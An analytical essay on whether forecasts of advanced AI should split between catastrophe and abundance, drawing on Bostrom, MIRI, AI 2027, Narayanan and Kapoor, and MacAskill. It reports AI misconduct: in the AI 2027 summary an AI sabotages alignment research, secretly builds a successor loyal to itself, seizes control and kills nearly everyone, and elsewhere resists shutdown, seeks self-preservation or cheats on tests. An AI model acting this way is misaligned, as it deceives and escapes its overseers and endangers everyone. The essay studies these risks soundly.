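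Averaging forecasts can make disagreement within a group look like a shared belief that either extreme is likely. If half the group expects a score of around 10 and the other half expects around 85, the average of their forecasts has two peaks, but no member's own forecast does. An average of experts' forecasts therefore can't show that Altman, Amodei or any other individual thinks either extreme is likely.

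An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, shows how hard it is even to identify two camps. A user posted that answers to a poll on extinction risk clustered at the low and high ends. The user argued that small disagreements about various probabilities would have produced a normal distribution, so people must be using fundamentally different methods to estimate p(doom). A commenter replied that the poll was no evidence of two peaks. It had offered four ranges of probability, and the two outer ranges, unlike the middle ones, are infinitely wide when measured in log-odds. If opinions vary widely, the outer ranges will collect many answers simply because they are wider.

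The commenter suggested that a single normal curve in log-odds would fit the results well, with a mean of about −2.5 (a p(doom) of 8%) and a standard deviation of about 5. If the four ranges were below 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%, this curve would put about 34% of people in the first, 19% in the second, 17% in the third and 31% in the fourth. A bar chart of these figures is high at both ends and low in the middle, although there is only one group of people and one peak in log-odds.

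The commenter was right that the poll didn't demonstrate two camps, but the suggested curve still describes a very large disagreement. About two-thirds of its respondents would be within one standard deviation of the mean, which covers p(doom) values from about 0.06% to about 92%. The curve's variance is 25, far above the threshold of 2, and on the ordinary 0–1 scale it does have two peaks, very close to 0 and 1. So the post's description of the answers as two-peaked and the commenter's objection could both be correct, on different scales. The poll doesn't show that people use different methods, because people using the same method with very different inputs could have given the same answers.

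A single peak is equally weak evidence that everyone belongs to one group. Ray and Lindsay fitted a mixture of three normal distributions to measurements of ancient Egyptian skulls from three periods, and the combined density had only one peak. Two schools of thought about AI could also produce a single peak in a survey if opinions within each varied enough.

Small samples often show peaks that aren't there. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which a researcher drew twelve samples of 50 numbers from a normal distribution, which has only one peak, and made a bar chart of each. Someone could reasonably have called about eight of the charts two-peaked. Rounding can also create false peaks. When male students at one Californian university reported their heights, there was a spike at exactly six feet, apparently because slightly shorter men had rounded up. People asked for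 a p(doom) have even less to measure, so many are likely to choose a round number such as 10% or 50%. Large surveys of AI researchers reduce the sampling problem, but they would also need exact answers to avoid spikes from rounding.

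## Why advanced AI might push outcomes to the extremes

A forecaster who expects AI to bring either ruin or plenty needs a reason to think that middling outcomes are unlikely. People usually give one or more of four reasons. Humanity may enter a condition it can never leave. AI may improve too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals may be as deadly as one with very wrong goals. And whoever prevails first may rule permanently.

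### States that are hard to leave

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. As Bostrom (2009) wrote in *The Future of Humanity*, "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct." An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from nearby states. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) called extinction "one attractor state" because a population that falls below a minimum size dies out.

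Bostrom's argument is about capability, roughly a civilisation's level of technology and economic development. He thinks everything people would recognise as the human condition occupies a narrow band on that scale. In the talk he called the band metastable, meaning that humanity can move around inside it for a long time but will probably leave it eventually. It can leave downwards, by going extinct, or upwards, by reaching technological maturity and spreading through space. Staying in the band permanently would be difficult. In the 2009 paper he points out that a deliberate halt to technological development would require every country and underground movement to comply for tens of thousands of years.

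An example with invented numbers shows how this makes intermediate outcomes unlikely over time. Suppose that in each decade humanity has a 2% chance of going extinct, a 6% chance of reaching a secure and mature state, and otherwise stays where it is. After one century there is still a 43% chance that it is in between. After five centuries that chance is below 2%, and maturity is three times as likely as extinction. This is too slow to support a forecast of extreme outcomes this century unless AI makes both much more likely. If AI raised the chance per decade to 12.5% for extinction and 37.5% for maturity, the chance of still being in between after a century would be only 0.1%.

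The blogger Tim Urban brought the idea to a large audience in 2015 with an article on Wait But Why. He pictured every species walking along a balance beam and eventually falling off on the side of extinction, as 99.9% have so far. He wrote that superintelligence might let humanity fall off the other side, into "species immortality", and that Bostrom considers immortality just as much of an attractor as extinction.

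Bostrom himself is more guarded. In the 2009 paper he says that a posthuman civilisation, one in which technology or economic growth has radically changed the human condition, could later revert to a human one, although the yearly chance of this might decline. In the talk he said that an intergalactic civilisation could keep going "with high probability", a weaker claim than Urban's that it would be impervious to extinction forever.

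The argument that middling outcomes are unlikely to last can also apply to very good ones. A mature civilisation with a constant 0.1% chance of extinction per decade would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. A very good outcome can last only if the risk keeps falling, as the time of perils hypothesis assumes it will.

A bigger difficulty is that greater capability does not guarantee a good outcome. Bostrom said in the talk that a civilisation might gain all the resources within its reach and then not use them for anything good. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, he imagines a sphere of technology expanding from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light. From outside, its growth might be simple and predictable, but the kinds of lives it contained, if any, would depend on how it started and developed. Absorbing states therefore give a reason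 to expect two peaks in humanity's level of technology, but the upper peak could include anything from a paradise to a tyranny.

### Improvement too fast to correct

People often reach tolerable results by making mistakes and then fixing them. Early cars and aeroplanes killed many of their users, and engineers and regulators spent decades making them safer. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year, people would have a year to make it safer.

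The usual reason for expecting such speed is a feedback loop. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that developers can redesign an AI system even after releasing it, and that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also cites the board game Go, in which AI progressed in about a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

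Feedback isn't enough to cause an explosion, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, as Bostrom acknowledged in 2009. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the point with a ratio, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains in a review:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of doing so. Suppose AI does all the research, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows down. Whether there is an intelligence explosion therefore depends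 on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder, which we can't infer from the feedback loop alone.

Brundage reports three objections to the idea of a sudden takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity that also limits human intelligence. All three wrote before AI contributed much to AI research, and Bengio has since become one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe. Hanson's objection is the most relevant to polarisation, because it would still apply if progress were very fast, as long as many projects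 advanced together.

Even a very fast takeoff would not push outcomes to the extremes by itself, though it would give people less time to change the direction in which AI was already taking the world. If that direction were mediocre but harmless, the world would just reach a mediocre outcome sooner. To predict extremes, a forecaster also needs a reason to think that AI with imperfect goals can't be harmless.

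### Alignment as pass or fail

The strongest version of that reason comes from MIRI, the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI believes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely behave as though it has goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

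The last step, which treats alignment as pass or fail, is the least intuitive, since one might expect slightly wrong goals to produce a slightly worse world. The best-known defence relies on two claims from Bostrom's book. The orthogonality thesis, in Brundage's summary, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence will not by itself make a system kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as preserving themselves, acquiring resources and preventing changes to their goals. For example, an AI that aimed to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and another that aimed to collect as much praise as possible would both benefit from having more computers, more electricity and nobody able to switch them off. If either were powerful enough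 to secure these at humanity's expense, people would lose out in much the same way, so many different errors in an AI's goals could lead to the same result.

A nearly right instruction can also have a terrible result. Brundage quotes Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who imagined that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. A weak system given the same instruction might do no worse than recommend seat belts and comedies, because it is much less able to exploit what the instruction leaves out.

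MIRI's own forecast for superintelligence built with current methods has a single peak, with almost all of the probability on extinction, and MIRI hopes governments will act aggressively enough to prevent that outcome. The pass-or-fail view gives a two-peaked forecast only if someone agrees with MIRI about what happens when alignment fails but is much more optimistic that it will succeed. That person also has to explain why success would bring abundance, since the people an aligned AI serves may want something selfish or merely unambitious.

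The pass-or-fail view is most convincing for a system that people can no longer correct. Models that cheat on tests are already misaligned to some extent, but their developers can catch them and try again. If AI gained power gradually, developers might find and fix many such failures before any could be fatal. MIRI's case is much stronger if systems quickly become too powerful to correct, or if early failures are too subtle to notice.

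### Lock-in

Bad governments have fallen to revolts, invasions and competition from better-run neighbours, and good ones have not lasted forever either. Lock-in would end this turnover by making one set of rulers or values permanent.

In his shorter chapter, Bostrom describes how it could happen under a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. A singleton could end wars and arms races, but it would also have no competitors. In the past, when a country adopted policies that stopped growth, other countries kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. New technology for surveillance and law enforcement might also protect a singleton from revolt at home. In the longer 2009 paper, Bostrom counts a global tyranny as an existential disaster if it is horrible enough and nobody could ever overthrow it.

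Lock-in makes extremes more likely because it stops good and bad periods from balancing out. Suppose the future would otherwise consist of 25 equally long regimes, each as likely to be good or bad as any other, whatever came before it. The average quality of that future would vary only a fifth as much as the quality of a single regime. But if the first regime lasts forever, the whole future is as good or bad as that regime.

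However, lock-in widens a forecast without necessarily splitting it into two peaks. The permanent dictator MacAskill and Assadi describe could create a society of any quality, and a permanent compromise between several powers could lock in a middling one. Lock-in produces two peaks only if those who might gain power would mostly create either wonderful or terrible worlds.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

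*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, combines these arguments in a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 system, and the company's algorithms improve as much in a week as they once did in a year. A committee that met every two weeks would have about two years of progress to consider each time.

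OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work. After someone leaks their memo to the press, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind, and the story splits in two at that decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 gradually gains control of the company, the economy and much of the government. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate a treaty to replace themselves with a single new system that serves a mixture of their goals. In mid-2030 that system uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone.

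In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside experts and gathers enough evidence to shut the system down. It then builds a less capable model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but it can't do much plotting without someone noticing. By studying it and other flawed models, the researchers learn how to build an aligned successor, Safer-2, by January 2028. America and China eventually make a deal in this ending too, but only the Chinese AI is misaligned, as Lifland explained in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

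If two members of the committee changed their votes, humanity would get the other ending. This makes the story a memorable illustration of a two-peaked future but weak evidence for one, because its writers chose to write exactly two endings. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to show what success might look like, and that with only one ending they might have seemed more confident than they were. They thought the race ending was more likely. They also tried to write a good ending in which a delay of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but they couldn't make one seem realistic. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier than it should expect at several points in the slowdown ending, so success there depends on more than the vote.

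Lifland's comments on the AIs' goals support the pass-or-fail view. He recalled giving the specific goals in the story a probability of only about 10% or 20%, because it is so hard to predict what an AI will end up pursuing. He was much more confident that the outcome would be disastrous once misaligned AIs were running everything and everyone deferred to them. He thinks this would happen one way or another, even without the story's biological weapons. The slowdown ending counts partly against the pass-or-fail view, however, because Safer-1 fails the test of alignment and people survive to learn from it.

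The race ending includes both abundance and catastrophe, and abundance comes first. By late 2029, most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and most people think alignment has been solved. The race ending would be near the top of the scale at that date and at the bottom a year later. A forecast can therefore have one peak for one year and two for the next. An executive who promises cures within a few years may be describing something that would happen in either ending.

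In the slowdown ending, the oversight committee grows to between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the president, who together control the most powerful AI in America. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 podcast on later work by the same writers, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. On that reading, the vote decides whether people survive, but how good the world is afterwards depends on what a small group does with its power.

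The AI 2027 team has since revised several of its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) points out that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI at the time of publication, but not its median. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for a superhuman coder later during 2025, then earlier at the start of 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

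The team's mid-year *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the events that the story places in September 2027 would happen between about December 2027 and September 2028. That delay hardly affects the argument for polarisation. A less noticed revision to the team's model in the same update matters more, because it lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff by including the training that developers need to do before a software improvement takes effect. Slower takeoffs leave more time to correct errors, so the revision slightly weakens the case for two peaks, even though AI has progressed nearly as fast as the team predicted.

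### A toy model of power and direction

A simple formula shows how growing power could push outcomes apart without anyone becoming more uncertain. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers are estimates. Let x be the direction in which AI takes the world, with positive values for good directions and negative values for bad ones. Suppose that x has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that mildly good and mildly bad directions are the most likely. Let k be the AI's capability. The outcome is then

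y = tanh(kx)

The hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, is nearly a straight line close to zero but flattens as it approaches −1 or 1. Here −1 stands for catastrophe and 1 for abundance.

| Capability, k | Outcomes within ±0.5 | Outcomes beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 42% | 14% |
| 3 | 15% | 62% |

The distribution of x is the same in every row. A moderately bad direction does moderate harm when AI is weak but leads close to catastrophe when AI is powerful. At k = 3, a direction of 0.5 gives an outcome of 0.91, and a direction of 2 gives almost exactly 1. For most values of x, the outcome then depends almost entirely on whether x is positive or negative, which is a smooth version of the pass-or-fail view. The curve of outcomes changes from one peak to two when k passes about 0.71, for the same reason that a wide normal curve in log-odds has peaks near 0 and 1 when converted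 to probabilities.

A more hopeful forecaster could move the mean of x to 0.67, which makes a good direction three times as likely as a bad one. At k = 3, about 57% of outcomes would then be above 0.9 and 12% below −0.9. The distribution still has two peaks, but the upper one is much larger.

The model produces peaks partly because tanh has limits. If the outcome were kx, more power would spread the outcomes further apart, but they would always have a single peak at zero. Extinction is a natural lower limit on how many people survive, although some futures could be worse than extinction. The upper limit is harder to justify, since a society that has ended most scarcity and disease might still improve in other ways.

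The model also assumes that the direction stays fixed while capability grows. If people can correct errors along the way, the spread of x shrinks. The distribution of outcomes depends only on k multiplied by that spread, so if capability rises sixfold, from 0.5 to 3, while corrections cut the spread to a sixth, the distribution stays the same, with 73% of it in the moderate range. Good corrections would also raise the mean of x, and with enough of them the forecast would have a single peak near abundance.

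Such corrections are easier when capability grows slowly. At a capability of 0.5, people can see which way things are going while most mistakes are still moderate. If capability jumps straight to 3, they may not see the direction until it is too late to change it.

Several actors could also weaken polarisation. If four equally powerful AI projects had independent directions, and the outcome depended on their average, the spread of x would halve. At k = 3, the share of outcomes beyond ±0.9 would fall from 62% to 33%. But if the projects used similar training methods, they might share the same flaw, and averaging would then reduce the spread very little. They might also cooperate at everyone else's expense, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project published its variant of the scenario partly because a single dominant company no longer seemed realistic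 at the start of 2026. In the variant, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The formula can't determine whether competitors restrain one another or only race harder.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, unlike the forecast in *AI 2027*, describes what they think should happen. The plan would change all three of these conditions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, so that development took about a decade instead of one year, and that companies in several countries would proceed slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Rodriguez and Cox add that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the process reversible.

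Kokotajlo told Semafor that anyone who wants to benefit from the growth and abundance needs to avoid the risks. His plan assumes that governments can change how strongly outcomes split between very good and very bad by controlling how fast AI gains power and how many chances people have to correct it. So someone who forecasts two peaks because companies are racing should expect less pronounced peaks if the race slows.

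## Outcomes between ruin and plenty

A forecaster who gives little probability to outcomes between ruin and plenty has to explain why several carefully described futures are unlikely. In some, AI spreads slowly and leaves the world richer but recognisable. In others, people survive and prosper but lose control, or waste most of what they could have achieved.

### Slow change through ordinary institutions

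The best-known account of an outcome between ruin and plenty is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but they expect the economic and social effects to take decades and people and organisations to remain in control.

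Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has to pass through several steps before it changes the economy. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use those products, and then workplaces, professions and laws adapt to them. Each step can only go so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published five months later, they point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see how much harm the delay does.

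Slow deployment makes both extremes less likely. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so a slower pace delays cures as well as disasters and gives people many chances to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also think many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They expect AI to have the same kinds of downsides as earlier technologies, such as inequality.

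Narayanan and Kapoor call the future they describe the "median outcome" but give no probabilities. A median has half the probability on each side, so it can fall in a range of outcomes that is very unlikely. Someone who gives 49% to ruin, 2% to the middle and 49% to plenty has a median in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly think the middle is more likely than that, but they don't say how much more likely.

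The guide adds that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", because their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. A reader who gives each account an even chance, and divides the *AI 2027* half equally between ruin and plenty, puts 25% on ruin, 50% on the middle and 25% on plenty. The largest peak is then in the middle, even though the reader takes both extremes seriously.

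Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the 2025 guide, they said they had barely discussed it because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

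In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that would, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

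The case for a slow path between ruin and plenty now depends more on how institutions will use AI than on AI's limits. For example, Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but point out that clinical trials take years. They regard this as a problem to solve and ask whether drug testing could be faster. Such reforms would bring benefits sooner, so the bottlenecks that keep the world on the slow path are partly a matter of choice.

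Evidence on how fast AI is spreading fits more than one forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, which suggests that barriers are lower than for past technologies, but it found no effect on the economy as a whole. That could mean integration is slow, or that AI is at the start of a productivity J-curve, in which output per worker stagnates while firms reorganise and then rises. People who expect rapid diffusion also argue that present-day data are a poor guide to future systems, which might learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment.

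The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, but better. Theahura sees no reason why it wouldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train AI on the recordings. This is a plausible route to much broader abilities, but it doesn't settle how fast the world would change. A regulator could still require years of human trials for a drug, no matter how capable the AI that designed it. The abilities matter most if they allow AI, or the people who own it, to get around the regulator.

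### Uneven abilities and modest ambitions

In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre argues against a two-peaked forecast partly on the grounds that weaker AI will change the world first. The other reasons concern what AI will be like and what people will want from it.

One argument for a middle outcome is that AI's abilities are uneven. Lovre thinks there could be AI mathematicians and scientists that far surpass people in their own fields but not elsewhere. If so, a system that solves problems no human can solve might still be unable to take over a country, which would also require skills such as persuasion, secrecy and logistics. theahura disputes this because training on more tasks might gradually fill in the gaps.

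Lovre also expects trade between people and AI systems to be easier than many others assume. An AI that can get much of what it wants by bargaining has less reason to risk a fight, which lowers the chance of ruin.

The remaining reason lowers the chance of a nearly perfect future. Lovre thinks alignment may be relatively easy but doubts that people would use it to pursue something as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition. Under that proposal, AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought more carefully. People might ask only for better medicine and higher incomes. Anyone convinced by all these reasons would move probability from both ends towards the middle. But the essay offers them as a quick list with a hand-drawn curve. It is evidence that a thoughtful person can reject the two-peaked forecast, but weaker evidence that the forecast is wrong.

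### Five worlds

In a joint blog post, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe five possible futures.

| World | What AI becomes | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | A useful technology that runs out of steam | Productivity rises somewhat |
| Futurama | A revolution like the industrial one, with AI as a tool | Large benefits overall, with some accidents and abuse |
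| AI-Dystopia | Much the same as in Futurama | Mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny, rich elite |
| Singularia | A superintelligent new species | Benevolent AI provides unlimited abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | A superintelligent new species | Extinction |

AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia fall between utopia and extinction. Anyone defending a two-peaked forecast has to give all three a low probability. A low probability has become easier to defend for AI-Fizzle, because AI has kept improving, and Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress to continue. It is harder to defend for the other two, because AI transforms the economy in both.

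Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, so even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't show which to expect. The difference depends on who controls the technology and how they use it. One commenter on the post observed that some people who worry about AI are arguing about Futurama and AI-Dystopia, while others are arguing about Singularia and Paperclipalypse. The commenter added that each camp takes its own pair for granted.

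The two camps also need different policies. Aaronson and Barak suggest that governments could keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia by using antitrust law and open science to spread access to AI. In a world heading for Paperclipalypse, wide access would be dangerous, and they doubt that anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced ban would help. They give no probabilities and warn that the real future could mix several worlds or move from one to another.

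### Losing control by degrees

Slow change can also end in catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that need weakens, and so does the pressure on institutions to treat people well.

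A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that rely on AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws can make it easier to replace more people with AI. This process doesn't require any AI to rebel or deceive anyone. Each step could look sensible to those who take it, because a firm or country that refused to use AI would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could permanently end humanity's influence over the future, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

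Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change that works through institutions, and they take comfort in the many opportunities people will have to shape it. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that those opportunities could disappear as institutions stop depending on people. A slow pace therefore doesn't guarantee a middling outcome, though someone looking halfway through the process might see a prosperous society with growing inequality and conclude that this was one. But slow change does give people time to respond while they still have votes, property and jobs, and the paper's argument doesn't show that they would fail to use that time.

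### Why abundance may fall short

The case for the upper peak may be weaker than it looks. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still waste most of its potential. He and Fin Moorhouse argue this in detail in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series.

One scale for the future's value scores extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. A best feasible future is one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Scores in between are defined by comparison with gambles. For example, a future scores 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A "mostly-great" future scores more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" scores more than 0.9.

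This definition makes low scores harder to accept than they first appear. Anyone who scores a pleasant future at 0.4 has to believe that a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They add that even a gamble that is better in this sense might be wrong to take.

Their test case is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at any one time live happy, free and peaceful lives, science keeps advancing, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably rank it near the top of any scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still have a moral flaw that removes most of its value, perhaps without anyone living there noticing. They point out that past societies practised slavery and denied women basic rights, and that often even the victims didn't see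 this as wrong.

One possible flaw is the treatment of digital beings, meaning computer programs whose welfare matters morally. If people own vast numbers of them like any other software, most of the population might live far worse than it could. Giving them full voting rights could also be a mistake, because they might soon outnumber humans and control society. That would be a terrible loss if human values have some special importance. The size of the population could be another flaw. If the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it, a small and happy civilisation achieves almost none of the value it could, but according to other theories, it is better than a vast population of less happy people.

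### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw could do so much damage because value may be the product of several factors instead of their average. A future might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because one score is very low.

Another case in the paper scores each future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The expected score is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores only 0.48. In this model, surviving futures cluster near zero, close to extinction in value, with a long thin tail towards the best outcomes rather than a second peak there.

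That model is pessimistic because its average score on every factor is only one half. A more hopeful forecaster might think that humanity will face five independent moral questions, that it has an 80% chance of answering each correctly, and that each wrong answer halves the future's value.

| Wrong answers | Probability | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 100% |
| One | 41% | 50% |
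| Two | 20% | 25% |
| Three or more | 6% | 12.5% or less |

The expected value is 59% of the maximum, and the most likely result is half the maximum. If there is also a 20% chance of extinction before humanity gets to these questions, the forecast becomes 20% at zero, 26% at full value, 33% at half value and the remaining 21% between zero and half. The apparent peak at full value has spread across lower values, even though humanity is likely to get any given question right.

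This result depends on how much value each mistake destroys. If each wrong answer destroyed 90% of the value instead of half, there would still be a 33% chance of full value, but every other future would have 10% of full value or less, leaving the middle nearly empty again. The result also depends on the questions being independent. If the same leaders or the same AI advisers settled all five, so that the answers were either all right or all wrong, there would be an 80% chance of full value and a 20% chance of about 3% of it.

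Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single mistake can eliminate most of the future's value, so their view is closer to the version with the 90% losses. "No Easy Eutopia" therefore shrinks the upper peak more than it fills the middle. It also changes what seems most worth doing. In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%.

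### Whether value has a limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range. Which kind a view is depends largely on whether it treats value as bounded, meaning that no future's value could exceed some maximum.

On the most plausible unbounded views, very few possible futures come close to the best one. These views hold that value is roughly proportional to the resources that people put to good use. Civilisation could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a society that used every reachable galaxy could miss most of that value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, so people would need to find those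 uses and devote most of the universe to them.

Setting a limit on value often doesn't solve the problem. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is tiny in comparison. A curve that eventually levels off is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the view is just as fussy as an unbounded one.

A view is easygoing only if it sets a fairly low limit on value and applies that limit only to the difference humanity makes. Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose that x units of good have a value of x / (1 + x), that x units of bad have a value of −x / (1 + x), and that one unit of good is a common-sense utopia around a single star. One such utopia scores 0.5, and a civilisation that filled all 10²² reachable stars with them would score almost exactly 1. Now suppose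 that one of those stars has a society as bad as the others are good. Scoring the good and the bad separately and then adding the results gives a total just under 0.5, so one bad star in 10²² removes half the value and the future is no longer mostly great.

If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, the one bad star hardly matters. This is an easygoing view. But if vast regions of happiness and misery exactly cancel out, giving the universe a score of 0, adding one more happy star system raises the score to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe that so small a change could turn a future no better than extinction into one on the verge of being mostly great.

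People who are unsure which view is right might average their scores. In one of the essay's examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, for an average of about 0.53. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give the unbounded view more weight, which would lower the score.

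These arguments matter much less for a forecast about disease and poverty over the next fifty years, because the other galaxies are irrelevant to it.

### Agreement and trade

A target can be narrow and still easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but there are plenty of aeroplanes because engineers set out to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), their next essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people might reach a near-best future by aiming for it.

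Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best. People with very different values now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. A civilisation that had plenty of both would have to decide what to use them for. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, but people might not want advice that challenged their values.

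They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy, and each would consider the result close to perfect. Groups could also share the same resources. If one valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they might agree to create beings with both.

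Trade works less well when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. It can also fail if a few people hold all the power, because those who care about what is best may have nothing to offer in exchange. Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat enormous numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If even a small share of such threats were carried out, the harm could outweigh much of the good elsewhere.

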